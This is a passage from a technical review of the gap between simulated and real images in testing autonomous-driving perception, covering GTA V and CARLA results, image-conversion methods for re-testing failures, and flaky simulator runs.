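The early layers of a detector apply small filters that respond to edges and fine patterns, and later layers combine these responses into parts and whole objects. Many detectors also rescale each filter's output using the average and spread recorded during training. Suppose a detector was trained on photographs, where one filter's output had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The edge of a car in a photograph gives 9, which becomes (9 − 5) / 2 = 2. In a game frame with lower contrast, the same edge gives 7, which becomes 1. If the next layer responds only to values above 1.5, it will not respond to the edge in the game frame, although a person would see it easily.

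One remedy is to rescale the features with statistics from the image itself. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) takes these statistics from only the slowly varying part of the features, which reflects lighting, contrast and weather more strongly than fine detail does. If that part of the game frame has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the edge becomes (7 − 4) / 1.5 = 2 again. A detector without such a correction can fail on a rendered car just because the whole frame has the wrong contrast.

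Texture can matter even when contrast is right. The review cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier on pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes. The classifier then relied more on shape and less on texture, and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave networks more dependent on texture than they need to be. A network that recognises tarmac or car paint partly by grain may respond differently to a smooth rendered copy.

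But texture is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The review also cites evidence that detectors trained on real and synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine local cues, and not in the early layers that respond to texture. Consistent with this, *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning* (2017) reports that detectors worked well on photographs when their feature layers were trained on photographs and then kept fixed while the remaining layers were trained on synthetic images. Features learned from photographs must therefore respond to rendered objects in a broadly similar way, which is encouraging for simulation testing.

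### Training on GTA V and testing on real streets

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues trained three copies of the Faster R-CNN detector on 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 GTA V screenshots, respectively, and a fourth on 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes. They tested all four on 7,481 KITTI photographs, requiring an IoU of 0.7. The table gives average precision for cars, which KITTI divides by size and visibility into three levels of difficulty.

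| Training images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from GTA V | 55.4% | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| 50,000 from GTA V | 68.6% | 50.1% | 39.3% |
| 200,000 from GTA V | 68.0% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| 2,975 from Cityscapes | 62.5% | 42.7% | 35.7% |

Training on game images gave better results than training on Cityscapes only when the game sets were large. The smallest GTA V set had more than three times as many images as Cityscapes but still did worse at every level. Differences in labeling may explain part of the larger sets' advantage. The researchers computed tight boxes around the game's cars from its internal data, but derived the Cityscapes boxes from coarse hand-drawn outlines. A detector trained on loose boxes will tend to draw them too, which lowers its score at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

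A later benchmark uses the 10,000 screenshots for training and Cityscapes for testing, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. According to *De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025), an early Faster R-CNN scored 30.1% on cars before adaptation and 39.0% after it. Adaptation here means further training with unlabelled photographs. In *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026), another detector, Deformable DETR, scored 48.9% after training on GTA V and 61.4% after adaptation with the help of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on photographs. Training on labelled Cityscapes photographs gave 75.9%.

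The size of this gap depends partly on how well researchers train the GTA V detector. *Align and Distill* (2024) made the comparison fairer by giving the detector trained only on GTA V the same image distortions and weight averaging that adapted detectors already had. That detector then outscored updated versions of all five earlier adaptation methods in the comparison, and only the paper's own new method beat it. Weaker training therefore accounted for some of the apparent domain gap.

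The detectors described as "trained only on GTA V" started from networks trained on photographs. *Align and Distill* used weights learned on COCO, which contains photographs of real cars, and Johnson-Roberson and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet. The results therefore measure how well a network already trained on photographs can learn from game images.

### What large pretrained networks have changed

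The longest record of progress comes from segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The usual score, mean IoU, compares the predicted and true areas of each class and averages over the classes. An older network trained on GTA V scored 37.1% on Cityscapes, according to *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026). A 2019 adaptation method raised this to 46.5%, but the effect varied by class. The score for cars rose from 44.1% to 84.3%, while the score for people fell from 59.4% to 58.6%, so the higher average did not mean better results on pedestrians.

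Pretraining on very large photo collections then brought a much bigger improvement. In the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), the best network trained on GTA V with an older design, ResNet-101, averaged 48.0% across three real datasets, while the best with a large pretrained network averaged 68.3%. By October 2026, SIFR, the network in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement*, had reached 71.3% on Cityscapes without training on that dataset's photographs.

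The same paper allows a more informative comparison because it lists results for networks trained on either GTA V or Cityscapes and then tested on two other sets of photographs. Neither version trained on photographs from the test sets. Each cell gives the score for GTA V training first, then for Cityscapes training.

| Network | Tested on BDD100K | Tested on Mapillary |
|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | 35.2% / 50.7% | 40.3% / 58.6% |
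| BlindNet (2024) | 41.3% / 51.8% | 47.1% / 60.2% |
| REIN (2024), large pretrained network | 60.4% / 63.5% | 66.1% / 74.0% |
| SIFR (2026), large pretrained networks | 62.5% / 67.6% | 72.0% / 78.5% |

In 2021, training on GTA V images instead of real street images lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 percentage points. By 2026, the loss was 5 to 7 points. The game set is about eight times the size of the Cityscapes set, so the loss per image is larger. Still, much of the older networks' loss evidently came from the networks themselves and not from anything permanent about GTA V's images.

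Real images remain valuable. In *TC-ADA* (2026), researchers trained segmentation networks on top of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and tested them on Cityscapes.

| Training data | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| GTA V only | 69.8% |
| GTA V and unlabelled Cityscapes photographs | 77.1% |
| GTA V, 46 labelled photographs and the rest unlabelled | 80.6% |
| All Cityscapes labels, without GTA V | 82.5% |
| All Cityscapes labels and GTA V | 81.8% |

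*Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reaches a similar score, about 77%, with unlabelled photographs. Once the network had all the real labels, adding GTA V images slightly lowered its score. In the same study, adding ordinary Cityscapes photographs to a bad-weather set slightly improved the network trained on it, so extra data from another source isn't always harmful.

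Both SIFR and the *TC-ADA* networks keep their large pretrained parts fixed and train only smaller parts around them. What these parts learn about cars from GTA V mostly carries over to photographs, so the pretrained features of a game car and a real car must be fairly similar. A detector built this way would probably show fewer renderer artefacts. However, these studies do not test photograph-trained detectors on game images, and a segmentation network can score well while mislabelling most of a distant pedestrian, who covers very few pixels.

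### Detectors trained on photographs and tested on CARLA

Simulation testing requires results in the opposite direction, from detectors trained on photographs and tested on renderings, and the results above don't imply them. A network trained only on clean, repetitive textures may perform poorly on varied real ones, while a network trained on varied photographs may do well on clean renderings. In Elmquist and colleagues' laboratory, for example, the gap was small for a detector trained on photographs and much larger for one trained on renderings.

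*Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) reports that a detector trained on real laser scans had trouble finding vehicles in scans simulated with CARLA, especially vehicles that KITTI's scheme would class as moderate or hard. The researchers had corrected for differences in how boxes were drawn in the two datasets, but not for differences in vehicle size. Rendered paint and shadows did not affect the result, so it shows that geometry and sensor modelling can cause a performance gap even without textures.

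The closest evidence for camera images is less direct. *CARLA2Real* (2024), which presents a tool for making CARLA's images more realistic, describes the difference in appearance between CARLA's images and real ones as substantial. Cheng and colleagues used an image generator to make CARLA-style copies of KITTI photographs with almost the same layout. Even in the best case, the detectors' results on the copies and the originals differed for more than one nearby object per image. Because the generator only imitated CARLA, the copies may exaggerate or understate the simulator's own effect on detectors. According to the review, researchers have explored synthetic data much less for validating detectors than for training them.

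### CARLA's simulated event camera

CARLA also simulates a very different sensor. An event camera doesn't record ordinary frames. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when its brightness changes by more than a set amount. If L is the logarithm of a pixel's brightness and C is the threshold, the pixel sends an event when

L(now) − L(before) = ±C.

With natural logarithms and a threshold of 0.2, brightness has to rise by about 22% to produce an event. Each event records the pixel's position, the time and whether the brightness rose or fell. A fixed camera therefore records almost no events from a parked car but many from the edges and surface details of a moving one.

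A real event camera times changes in brightness to within microseconds. CARLA imitates it by comparing successive rendered frames, so faults in the rendering can carry over to the events. Tan, Kumar and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, ran the simulator at about 30 frames per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves half a metre between frames, and no frame shows what happened in between.

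They trained seven copies of a detector to find vehicles and pedestrians at road junctions. Each copy had about 2,300 seconds of training data, but the share of real data rose in steps from zero in the first copy to six sevenths in the last. The table gives mean average precision for four of the seven copies.

| Real share of training data | Validation set | Day and night test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|
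| 0% | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 29% | 30.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| 57% | 31.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 86% | 12.2% | 15.7% | 12.6% |

On the day and night test, the detector with the most real training data scored almost four times as high as the one trained only in CARLA. The paper describes the test data as entirely real in one place and about half simulated in another. The CARLA-only detector's low score fits the first description better, since that detector scored much higher on the validation set, which was 47% simulated.

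The detector trained on the most real data did best on the day and night test but worst on the validation set. It may have had trouble with the simulated events, which is the failure that should concern someone testing detectors in simulation. But this is a single training run, and Tan and colleagues suggest overfitting as another possible cause. They didn't train a detector only on real events or publish separate scores for the simulated half of the validation set, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Its figures also can't be applied to CARLA's ordinary camera, because they depend partly on how CARLA imitates the timing and noise of an event sensor.

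### Separating the appearance gap from the content gap

Researchers have worked far more on the appearance gap than on the content gap, partly because the content gap is harder to address, according to *Scalable Modular Synthetic Data Generation for Advancing Aerial Autonomy* (2022).

To measure how much appearance and content each contribute to the domain gap, a tester has to change one while holding the other fixed. Suppose a detector has an average precision of 0.75 on photographs of ordinary traffic, 0.70 on exact rendered copies of those photographs, and 0.55 on a simulator's own traffic. Appearance accounts for 0.05 of the total gap of 0.20, and content for 0.15. Now suppose a team stages the simulator's traffic with real cars, and the detector scores 0.65 on photographs of the staged scenes. Measured this way, content accounts for 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10 and appearance for 0.65 − 0.55 =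 0.10.

Both calculations are correct. In this example, rendering does twice as much harm in the simulator's traffic as in ordinary traffic, so the split depends on which traffic the tester uses to measure that harm. Falsification searches concentrate on unusual scenes, so the appearance gap may be large in the scenes a search returns even if it is small on copies of ordinary traffic.

*Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022) describes a dataset that combines real images, exact rendered copies and further renderings that each vary a different aspect of the scene. The researchers used it to compare training sets, but running one fixed detector on all the versions would measure how each aspect affects detection. GTA V allows a similar test of lighting. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues paused the game and captured the same scene in several kinds of weather, with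 every car in the same place.

Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog to real Cityscapes photographs, so only the appearance changes and the roads and cars stay the same. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection* applied the same detector design and adaptation method to this dataset, to the GTA V benchmark and to a change from one real dataset to another. The GTA V scores are for cars only, while the others are averages over several classes.

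| Change from training to testing | Without adaptation | Adapted | Trained on the test domain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to foggy Cityscapes | 29.5% | 48.1% | 48.7% | 97% |
| GTA V to Cityscapes | 48.9% | 61.4% | 75.9% | 46% |
| Cityscapes to BDD100K | 29.1% | 39.2% | 66.2% | 27% |

The change in appearance alone lowered the detector's accuracy by 19 percentage points in fog, and adapting with unlabelled foggy images recovered nearly all of that loss. For GTA V, adapting with unlabelled images recovered less than half of the gap. This suggests that content accounts for a good part of what remained, although textures may be harder to adapt to than fog. Moving between real datasets lowered accuracy even more, so a large loss need not come from rendering. BDD100K also has many more training photographs than Cityscapes, which makes its figure in the last column harder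 to match.

In paired and rebuilt scenes, lighting appears to matter most. Fokkinga and colleagues' detector did about equally well on photographs and rendered copies of most KITTI videos, so the rendered appearance did little harm on average in ordinary daytime traffic. But at the simulated Eindhoven intersection, the gap between real and simulated results more than tripled at night. This was probably because of how the simulator rendered darkness and headlights, although the real traffic may also have differed between day and night.

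On this evidence, neither the content gap nor the appearance gap is always larger. The content gap is probably larger for a detector trained on photographs in clear daylight, and the appearance gap in fog or darkness. The distinction matters to a tester because a failure caused by an odd but possible arrangement of cars may recur on real camera images, while one caused by a renderer artefact won't.

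### What an accuracy gap implies for a single failure

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real worlds, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a given system does in each. A robust detector can have a small performance gap even when simulated and real images look quite different.

Although a performance gap can't show which failures recur, the averages behind it can set limits on the recurrence rate. Let p be the share of rendered scenes on which a detector fails and q the share of their real counterparts on which it fails. The recurrence rate r must then satisfy

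max(0, p + q − 1) / p ≤ r ≤ min(1, q / p).

If the detector fails on 24% of the rendered scenes and 6% of the real ones, at most a quarter of the simulated failures can recur, and possibly none do. The rest are false alarms. If the rates are reversed, every simulated failure might recur, but the simulation can find at most a quarter of the real failures. Clean optics and noise-free images in the simulation could cause this second pattern.

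These limits apply only when both rates come from the same detector and the same scenes. The GTA V to Cityscapes scores can't provide these two rates, because they compare networks with different training on a single set of photographs. A falsification search also changes p because it looks for failures, so the tester would need the failure rate on real images of the scenes the search selected, not of traffic in general.

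Mixed training data can make a gap look smaller without improving the simulator. The *TC-ADA* network, trained with 46 labelled photographs, came within 2 percentage points of one trained on every Cityscapes label. This shows how few labels it needed, but doesn't show how it would behave in a GTA V test. If a developer trains a detector on both photographs and game images and puts it in a car, the game's style should cause fewer false alarms. But the detector may also have learned the game's few car models, in which case passing a test in the game is weaker evidence that it will detect unfamiliar cars on the road.

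Training and testing also need different kinds of simulator. The review cites several studies in which making synthetic images more varied improved training more than making them more realistic. A developer can therefore give cars impossible colours and textures to make a detector more robust. But an engineer learns very little when a detector misses such a car in a test. The review concludes that simulated tests can reproduce many of the trends in real ones, but that their validity depends on how faithful and representative the simulation is.

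The review also reports that large pretrained models have become more robust but still lose substantial accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, especially where training data are scarce. ViTDet, a detector built on a vision transformer, performs well on unfamiliar images after very large-scale pretraining but much less well after training on smaller datasets, and DETR does comparatively poorly. Because robustness varies between detectors, a tester can't assume that the domain gap published for one detector applies to another, even in the same simulator.

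## Converting simulated frames into realistic images and testing again

A tester can check whether rendering caused a failure by using a neural network to redraw the simulated frame in the style of real photographs, keeping the scene the same, and then running the detector again. If the detector missed a car in the game frame but finds it in the redrawn one, the game's textures or lighting probably caused the miss. This is inexpensive because the tester needs no track, matching photographs or virtual copy of a real street. But the redrawn frame is still synthetic, so the tester can only use the result to predict whether the failure would recur on a real camera image.

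Researchers convert simulated frames into realistic images in two main ways. In label-to-image synthesis, a generator creates a realistic image using only the simulator's label map, which records a class such as road or car for every pixel. Image translation starts from the simulator's picture and changes its style. This preserves more of the scene, such as a car's colour, but can also preserve more of the simulator's artificial look.

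### Filling in a simulator's outlines

Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, asked whether tests on synthetic images uncover the same failures as tests on real ones. They worked in two steps:

1. They took the label maps of real Cityscapes photographs and used vid2vid, a video generator trained on Cityscapes, to make an artificial version of each photograph. Both versions have the same labels, so running one network on both shows how much the generator changes the results.
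2. They fed label maps from CARLA to the same generator.

They argue that a CARLA label map differs less from a real label map than a CARLA image differs from a photograph. If test results carry over from the artificial Cityscapes images to the photographs, results on converted CARLA scenes should therefore also carry over to similar real scenes.

The network under test, HRNetV2-W48, is a 19-class segmentation network, not a detector, and was trained on Cityscapes photographs. The researchers used two sets of paired images. Set A has 500 photographs with hand-drawn labels, and set B has 15,000 video frames labelled by a stronger network. The stronger network belongs to the same family as the one under test, so the two may share mistakes, which would not count as errors. The artificial images in set B look better than those in set A because vid2vid needs smooth video and the frames in set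 A often jump. For the CARLA step, the researchers simulated 100 videos of about 140 frames each.

Rosenzweig and colleagues measured transferability in three ways. The simplest was to compute the network's mean IoU on each photograph and on its artificial version, then correlate the two scores across images. The correlation was 0.403 on set A and 0.457 on set B, so one score accounts for only 16% and 21% of the variation in the other. For cars and for people, the correlation was about 0.7, which accounts for roughly half the variation. They call this surprisingly strong, and it is the best evidence in the study that a generated image can predict where a network will do badly on a real one.

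They also compared the kinds of mistake. Let Y(c, i) be the pixels of image i that belong to class c, and O(c, k, i) those among them that the network assigns to class k. The share

|O(c, k, i)| / |Y(c, i)|

is the network's accuracy on class c when k = c, and otherwise the rate at which it mistakes c for k. If 1,000 pixels show a pedestrian and the network labels 700 of them person, 200 building and 100 road, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The researchers averaged each share over the photographs and over the artificial images. In set B, the averages were similar for classes that cover large areas, such as road, pavement and buildings. Elsewhere they often differed, most visibly in the converted CARLA scenes, and the researchers concluded that errors do not always transfer. Even similar averages can hide different errors, as they can with average precision.

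For the third measure, they tried to tell real and artificial inputs apart from the network's output alone. They described each connected region of the output by 35 values, such as its size and the network's uncertainty along its edge, and a program learned simple rules for predicting which kind of image the region came from. If the network behaved identically on both kinds, the rules would do no better than chance, but they worked well, and on average even better on regions that were entirely wrong. The test is strict, however, because a network that was slightly less certain about the edges of every artificial car would fail it even if it found exactly the same cars in both versions.

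On the converted CARLA scenes, the network's mean IoU was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the artificial version of set A. Both scores are low, so failures were common and a failure in one converted scene is weak evidence of a problem specific to that scene. The researchers suggest that some CARLA videos contain things that are difficult for the network, but the generator may also have rendered them badly. In one converted frame, it produced an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign. The study did not start from simulated failures, and Rosenzweig and colleagues left an active search for weak spots to future work. They expect the method to extend to object detection, with average precision as the score.

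### Translating game frames

A translation network alters game frames and usually trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the altered frames from photographs. The translation network learns to produce frames that the discriminator mistakes for photographs. The discriminator can use any difference it finds, including differences in content. GTA V frames usually have sky at the top, where Cityscapes photographs often have trees, and the bottom of a Cityscapes photograph shows the bonnet of the camera car with its star logo. Earlier translation networks therefore added trees to the sky and star logos to the road, as *Enhancing photorealism enhancement* (Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun, 2021) showed.

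To prevent this, they gave the discriminator only small patches, about 7% of a frame instead of the usual 30% to 50%, and compared game patches with photographic patches of similar content. Their network also receives the surface properties that GTA V stores before computing the lighting, such as distance, material and gloss. A penalty limits changes to the structure of the frame. In 50,000 comparisons, crowd workers consistently judged the network's frames more realistic than the untouched game frames and the output of every other method.

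The network makes car paint glossier and asphalt smoother, as a tester would want, but it also turns dry hills green, which changes the content of the scene. Pedestrians close to the camera are rare in the real datasets, and the network changes them less convincingly. This weakness is a problem for safety testing, where a realistic nearby pedestrian matters more than a realistic road surface. According to *CARLA2Real*, the developers of a rival method noticed that Richter's network also removed palm trees and added unnatural light to cars.

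Richter and colleagues also tried SPADE, a label-to-image generator trained on Cityscapes, on scenes from GTA V. SPADE's frames were less like Cityscapes than the untouched game frames were, with a kernel inception distance (KID) of 77.4 against 41.4. Like FID, KID is lower when two sets of images are more alike. Richter and colleagues attribute SPADE's worse score partly to differences between the game's layouts and those in Cityscapes, which weakens the assumption that a generator trained on real label maps will work well on simulated ones. CARLA's layouts may differ less from vid2vid's training data than GTA V's did from SPADE's, but that would need checking.

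Richter's network took half a second per frame. *CARLA2Real* applied the method in CARLA at 13 frames per second, and *REGEN* (2025) developed a real-time version for games. *CARLA2Real* tested whether enhanced frames produced more realistic features and better training data for segmentation, while Richter and colleagues measured realism. Neither study re-tested the failures a detector made in simulation, so their results don't show how many false alarms the enhancement would remove.

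### Video world models

A video world model learns from recordings to generate driving videos, so it can supply motion as well as appearance. *RealWeather* (2026) adapts one to convert real driving videos from clear to bad weather and back while preserving the scene. If a detector fails in simulated rain, the tester could use this method to add rain to real clear-weather footage with a similar layout, instead of converting the simulated frames, and test again with only the rain being artificial.

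Much of the evaluation of these models concerns the videos themselves. *WorldLens* (2025) includes an automatic judge that flags near-collisions and implausible motion in generated videos and in videos from CARLA. *Drive&Gen* (2025) comes closer to testing by evaluating video generators together with a driving model that plans from images.

*DriveOddsBench* (2026) tests whether generated futures occur as often as they would in reality. Eleven models each generated 16 possible continuations for each of 200 real driving histories. If a model gets the odds right, the real value of a measurement such as the gap to the car in front should be equally likely to take any rank among the generated values. All eleven models failed this test and underestimated their uncertainty. A tester can use these models to find possible failures, but the share of videos that show a failure isn't a reliable estimate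 of its probability. The benchmark concerns how traffic develops, so it doesn't show whether a converted simulator frame looks right.

### What a vanished or persistent failure means

If a detector misses a parked car in a game frame but finds it after conversion, the rendering may have caused the miss, or the generator may have replaced an odd-looking car with a more typical one or lightened the shadow that hid it. Similarly, a false detection can disappear because the generator painted over the poster that caused it. Some failures are also so close to the detection threshold that almost any change to the image would remove them. Diffusion models produce an image by removing random noise step by step, and different starting noise gives a different image, so a tester can convert the same frame ten times. A failure that disappears all ten times is stronger evidence that the rendering caused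 it than one that disappears once.

If the failure persists after conversion, the car's position or occlusion may be the cause, in which case the failure may well recur on the road. But the generator may also have blurred the car. If it erased the car, the tester would count a miss because the label remains, even though there is no car to detect. A generator that preserves outlines also preserves the shapes of the simulator's crude 3D models, so a failure caused by a badly shaped virtual pedestrian could survive conversion but not occur with real pedestrians.

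The tester can estimate what share of the failures the generator causes by also converting scenes in which the detector succeeded. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cars.

| Result in the game frame | Cars | Missed after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Found | 900 | 225 (25%) |

The bottom row shows that conversion makes the detector miss a quarter of the cars it had found before, so the 30 persistent failures look like ordinary damage from the conversion. If the detector had missed only 2% of those cars after conversion, the same 30 failures would be worth following up with a real-world test.

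As another control, the tester can pass real photographs through the generator and count the cars that the detector finds in the originals but misses in the converted versions. Rosenzweig's first step allows this comparison for label maps. *DriveOddsBench* similarly sends each real video through the world model's own compression before measuring it, so that real and generated videos have the same reconstruction flaws.

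### Checking that the object is still there

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, checked converted images automatically. They redrew frames from the Udacity simulator to show other seasons, weather conditions and places, then tested four lane-keeping networks on the converted images. Because a change in the road's shape would change the correct steering angle, they used a segmentation network to outline the road before and after conversion. They discarded any image that scored below 0.9 on OC-TSS, which measures how well the two outlines agree on a scale from 0 to 1.

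They then showed 108 pairs of images to people, who reached a clear verdict on 87. The check had accepted 51 of these, and people judged 3 of the 51 invalid. Baresi and colleagues report this as a 3% error rate, dividing the 3 errors by all 87 pairs. But people judged only 23 of the 87 invalid, so the check accepted 13% of the invalid ones. It also rejected 16 of the 64 valid ones, or 25%.

Those rejections can hide detector failures. If a converted pedestrian is valid but hard to see, the segmentation network may miss the pedestrian for the same reason the detector does. The check then discards an image showing a failure that might have recurred. A tester who automates the check should review a sample of the rejected images.

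A check on classes can also miss the loss of a single object. Suppose a frame shows a nearby pedestrian covering 50,000 pixels and a distant one covering 1,000. If the generator erases the distant pedestrian, 98% of the pedestrian area remains, and the image would pass a simple overlap check. A detector test needs a separate comparison for each labelled object. It may also need details that outlines leave out, such as whether a traffic light is red. Baresi and colleagues extended their method to CARLA, where a driving system with cameras and LiDAR ran 25 red lights in converted scenes and none in the originals.

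People can make these comparisons too. For the few dozen failures that a search may return, looking at every pair takes minutes.

Inpainting avoids part of the problem by repainting only what lies outside a protected area. Baresi and colleagues protected the road. Someone testing a detector could instead protect the car it missed and repaint the surroundings, then protect the surroundings and repaint the car. If the detector finds the car after only the surroundings change, the car's paint and texture can't be the whole explanation for the miss.

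### Why realism scores don't predict agreement

Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of converting frames, testing each in 36 simulated drives. The failures in the table are collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Images that the check rejected | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the whole image by text instruction | 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting around the road | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting, then reworking the whole image | 12% | 92 |

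Editing by instruction produced 69% of the failures, and people rated its images the least realistic of the three. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic images may have misled the networks. A large number of failures is therefore a poor reason to choose a converter. Nobody re-tested the 600 failures on real images, so we don't know how many would recur.

However, greater realism doesn't guarantee that the detector's errors apply to the original scene. Richter and colleagues point out that a generator could achieve an excellent KID by ignoring the game frame and reproducing a photograph from the real dataset. The detector would then be tested on a different street. In practice, translators can alter the scene in less extreme ways. Cycada, an earlier translator, invented extra objects, yet its KID of 12.3 was close to the 11.0 of Richter's network. Scores for whole images also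 give little weight to small objects. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills 0.05% of a Cityscapes photograph, so erasing that pedestrian would barely affect a realism score.

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, tested whether image-quality scores match a detector's behaviour. They ran YOLOv3, by then an old detector, on KITTI photographs and on virtual copies converted by pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs of images, and CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections. They found that existing scores did not consistently match the behaviour of the system under test. OC-TSS, which measures only the class that matters for the task, did best. They also list generator errors, including omitted and invented objects.

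A smaller gap in average accuracy doesn't guarantee that simulated and real tests agree, either. In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving*, Amini and Nejati (2024) report that translating simulated test images narrowed that gap and increased the correlation between tests on fixed images and tests in simulation. Both kinds of test were synthetic, however. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 mapping that reducing a discrepancy alone doesn't show that simulated and physical tests give the same result. Of the 235 studies they mapped, 76% aim to reduce the gap.

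Paired images allow a direct test of a converter. Suppose a detector misses 100 cars in the virtual copies of KITTI. It also misses 40 of them in the matching photographs, so the other 60 failures are false alarms. A good converter should remove most of the 60 and few of the 40. If it removes 50 of the 60 and 5 of the 40, then 35 of the remaining 45 failures recur, and the recurrence rate rises from 40% to 78%. If it removes half of each group, the rate stays at 40%, however realistic the converted images look.

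## Failures caused by the renderer or simulator alone

A detector failure that occurs only in simulation can come from how the image is rendered, the objects in the scene, the timing, or chance differences between runs. More realistic rendering doesn't correct a misplaced car or an image that arrives late. Researchers have studied some of these causes more than others, often without running a detector.

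### Faults in the picture and the scene

A game engine loads detailed textures while it runs, so a car can appear with a blurred or blank surface if the engine draws it before its texture has loaded. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues advise testers to control texture loading, lighting and reflections from surface water before testing perception. They ran no detector, so these are plausible causes of missed detections, not documented ones. The nearest documented case is the renderer artefact in the model-car tests, but that network steered the car rather than detecting objects, and nobody traced its failures to a particular texture or shadow.

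Objects can also float or intersect. For example, a program that places cars using a flat map could leave one hovering over a dip or sunk into a slope. A detector might miss such a car because its wheels and the shadow beneath it are in the wrong place. Fremont and colleagues removed misplaced cars from their GTA V images before testing, so their results don't document this kind of failure either.

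Some simulated scenes are physically impossible. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a CARLA run in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In another run, the car left the road for no apparent reason, entered a car park and hit a building. CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the car in both runs, without a neural detector.

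The simulator may also fail to create an object that the tester requested. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it created. If a tester uses the request as ground truth, a pedestrian who never appeared counts as one the detector missed. Computing the ground-truth boxes from the finished scene avoids this error.

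There is better evidence that unrealistic 3D models cause failures. YOLOv8 had trouble with the simulated trucks at Eindhoven, and some CARLA pedestrian models affected a segmentation network. But neither result shows that a real truck or person of the same shape would have been easier to recognise.

### Images that arrive late

A game engine repeatedly reads inputs, updates the positions of objects and draws a frame. If it draws between two position updates, the frame can lag behind the simulated world, or the engine may have to estimate where objects are. Chance and colleagues warn that both the lag and the estimates could affect perception tests.

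If a pedestrian runs across the road at 5 metres per second and the image is 50 milliseconds old, the pedestrian has moved 25 centimetres since then. If the true box is 50 centimetres wide, a detector that perfectly outlines the pedestrian in the image gets an IoU of 25 / 75 = 0.33 and fails at a threshold of 0.5. Drawing the true boxes on the frames would reveal the fault, because the boxes would all be shifted in the direction of motion. Chance and colleagues measured only positions, so no detector failure from this mechanism has been documented either.

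Messages between programs can also go missing. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, connected a pedestrian-warning system to a simulator that sent data every 40 milliseconds. About a fifth of the messages never arrived, which left gaps of 80 milliseconds. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times, kept the most common result, and concluded that the losses had not affected their findings.

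### Runs that differ when repeated

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, added rendering effects and concurrency as possible causes of flakiness in simulated driving tests. Concurrency means that parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order.

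Chance and colleagues ran each of six scenes at a CARLA junction 1,000 times and measured how far the positions of cars and pedestrians varied. The largest standard deviation was 59 centimetres, in a scene where a car hits a pedestrian. It was 3 centimetres in a scene with two cars that don't collide, and scenes with only pedestrians barely varied. Testers can prevent much of this variation. When the researchers kept the computer's load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision, the deviation stayed under 1 centimetre in every scene.

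Amini and colleagues measured how often a test's verdict changes when the test is repeated. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a fifth, and ran every test ten times. The table gives the share of tests that passed at least once and failed at least once.

| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Distance to vehicles | Distance to static objects and pavement | Reaching the destination |
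|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (100 tests) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in AI | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in AI on an empty road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

The same simulator and driving software gave unstable lane-keeping verdicts in 67% of tests in a small town with traffic, but in under 1% on an empty single-lane road. A published rate for a simulator is therefore a poor guide to a different kind of scene. Other studies report rates within this range. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for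 Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the researchers discarded the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky.

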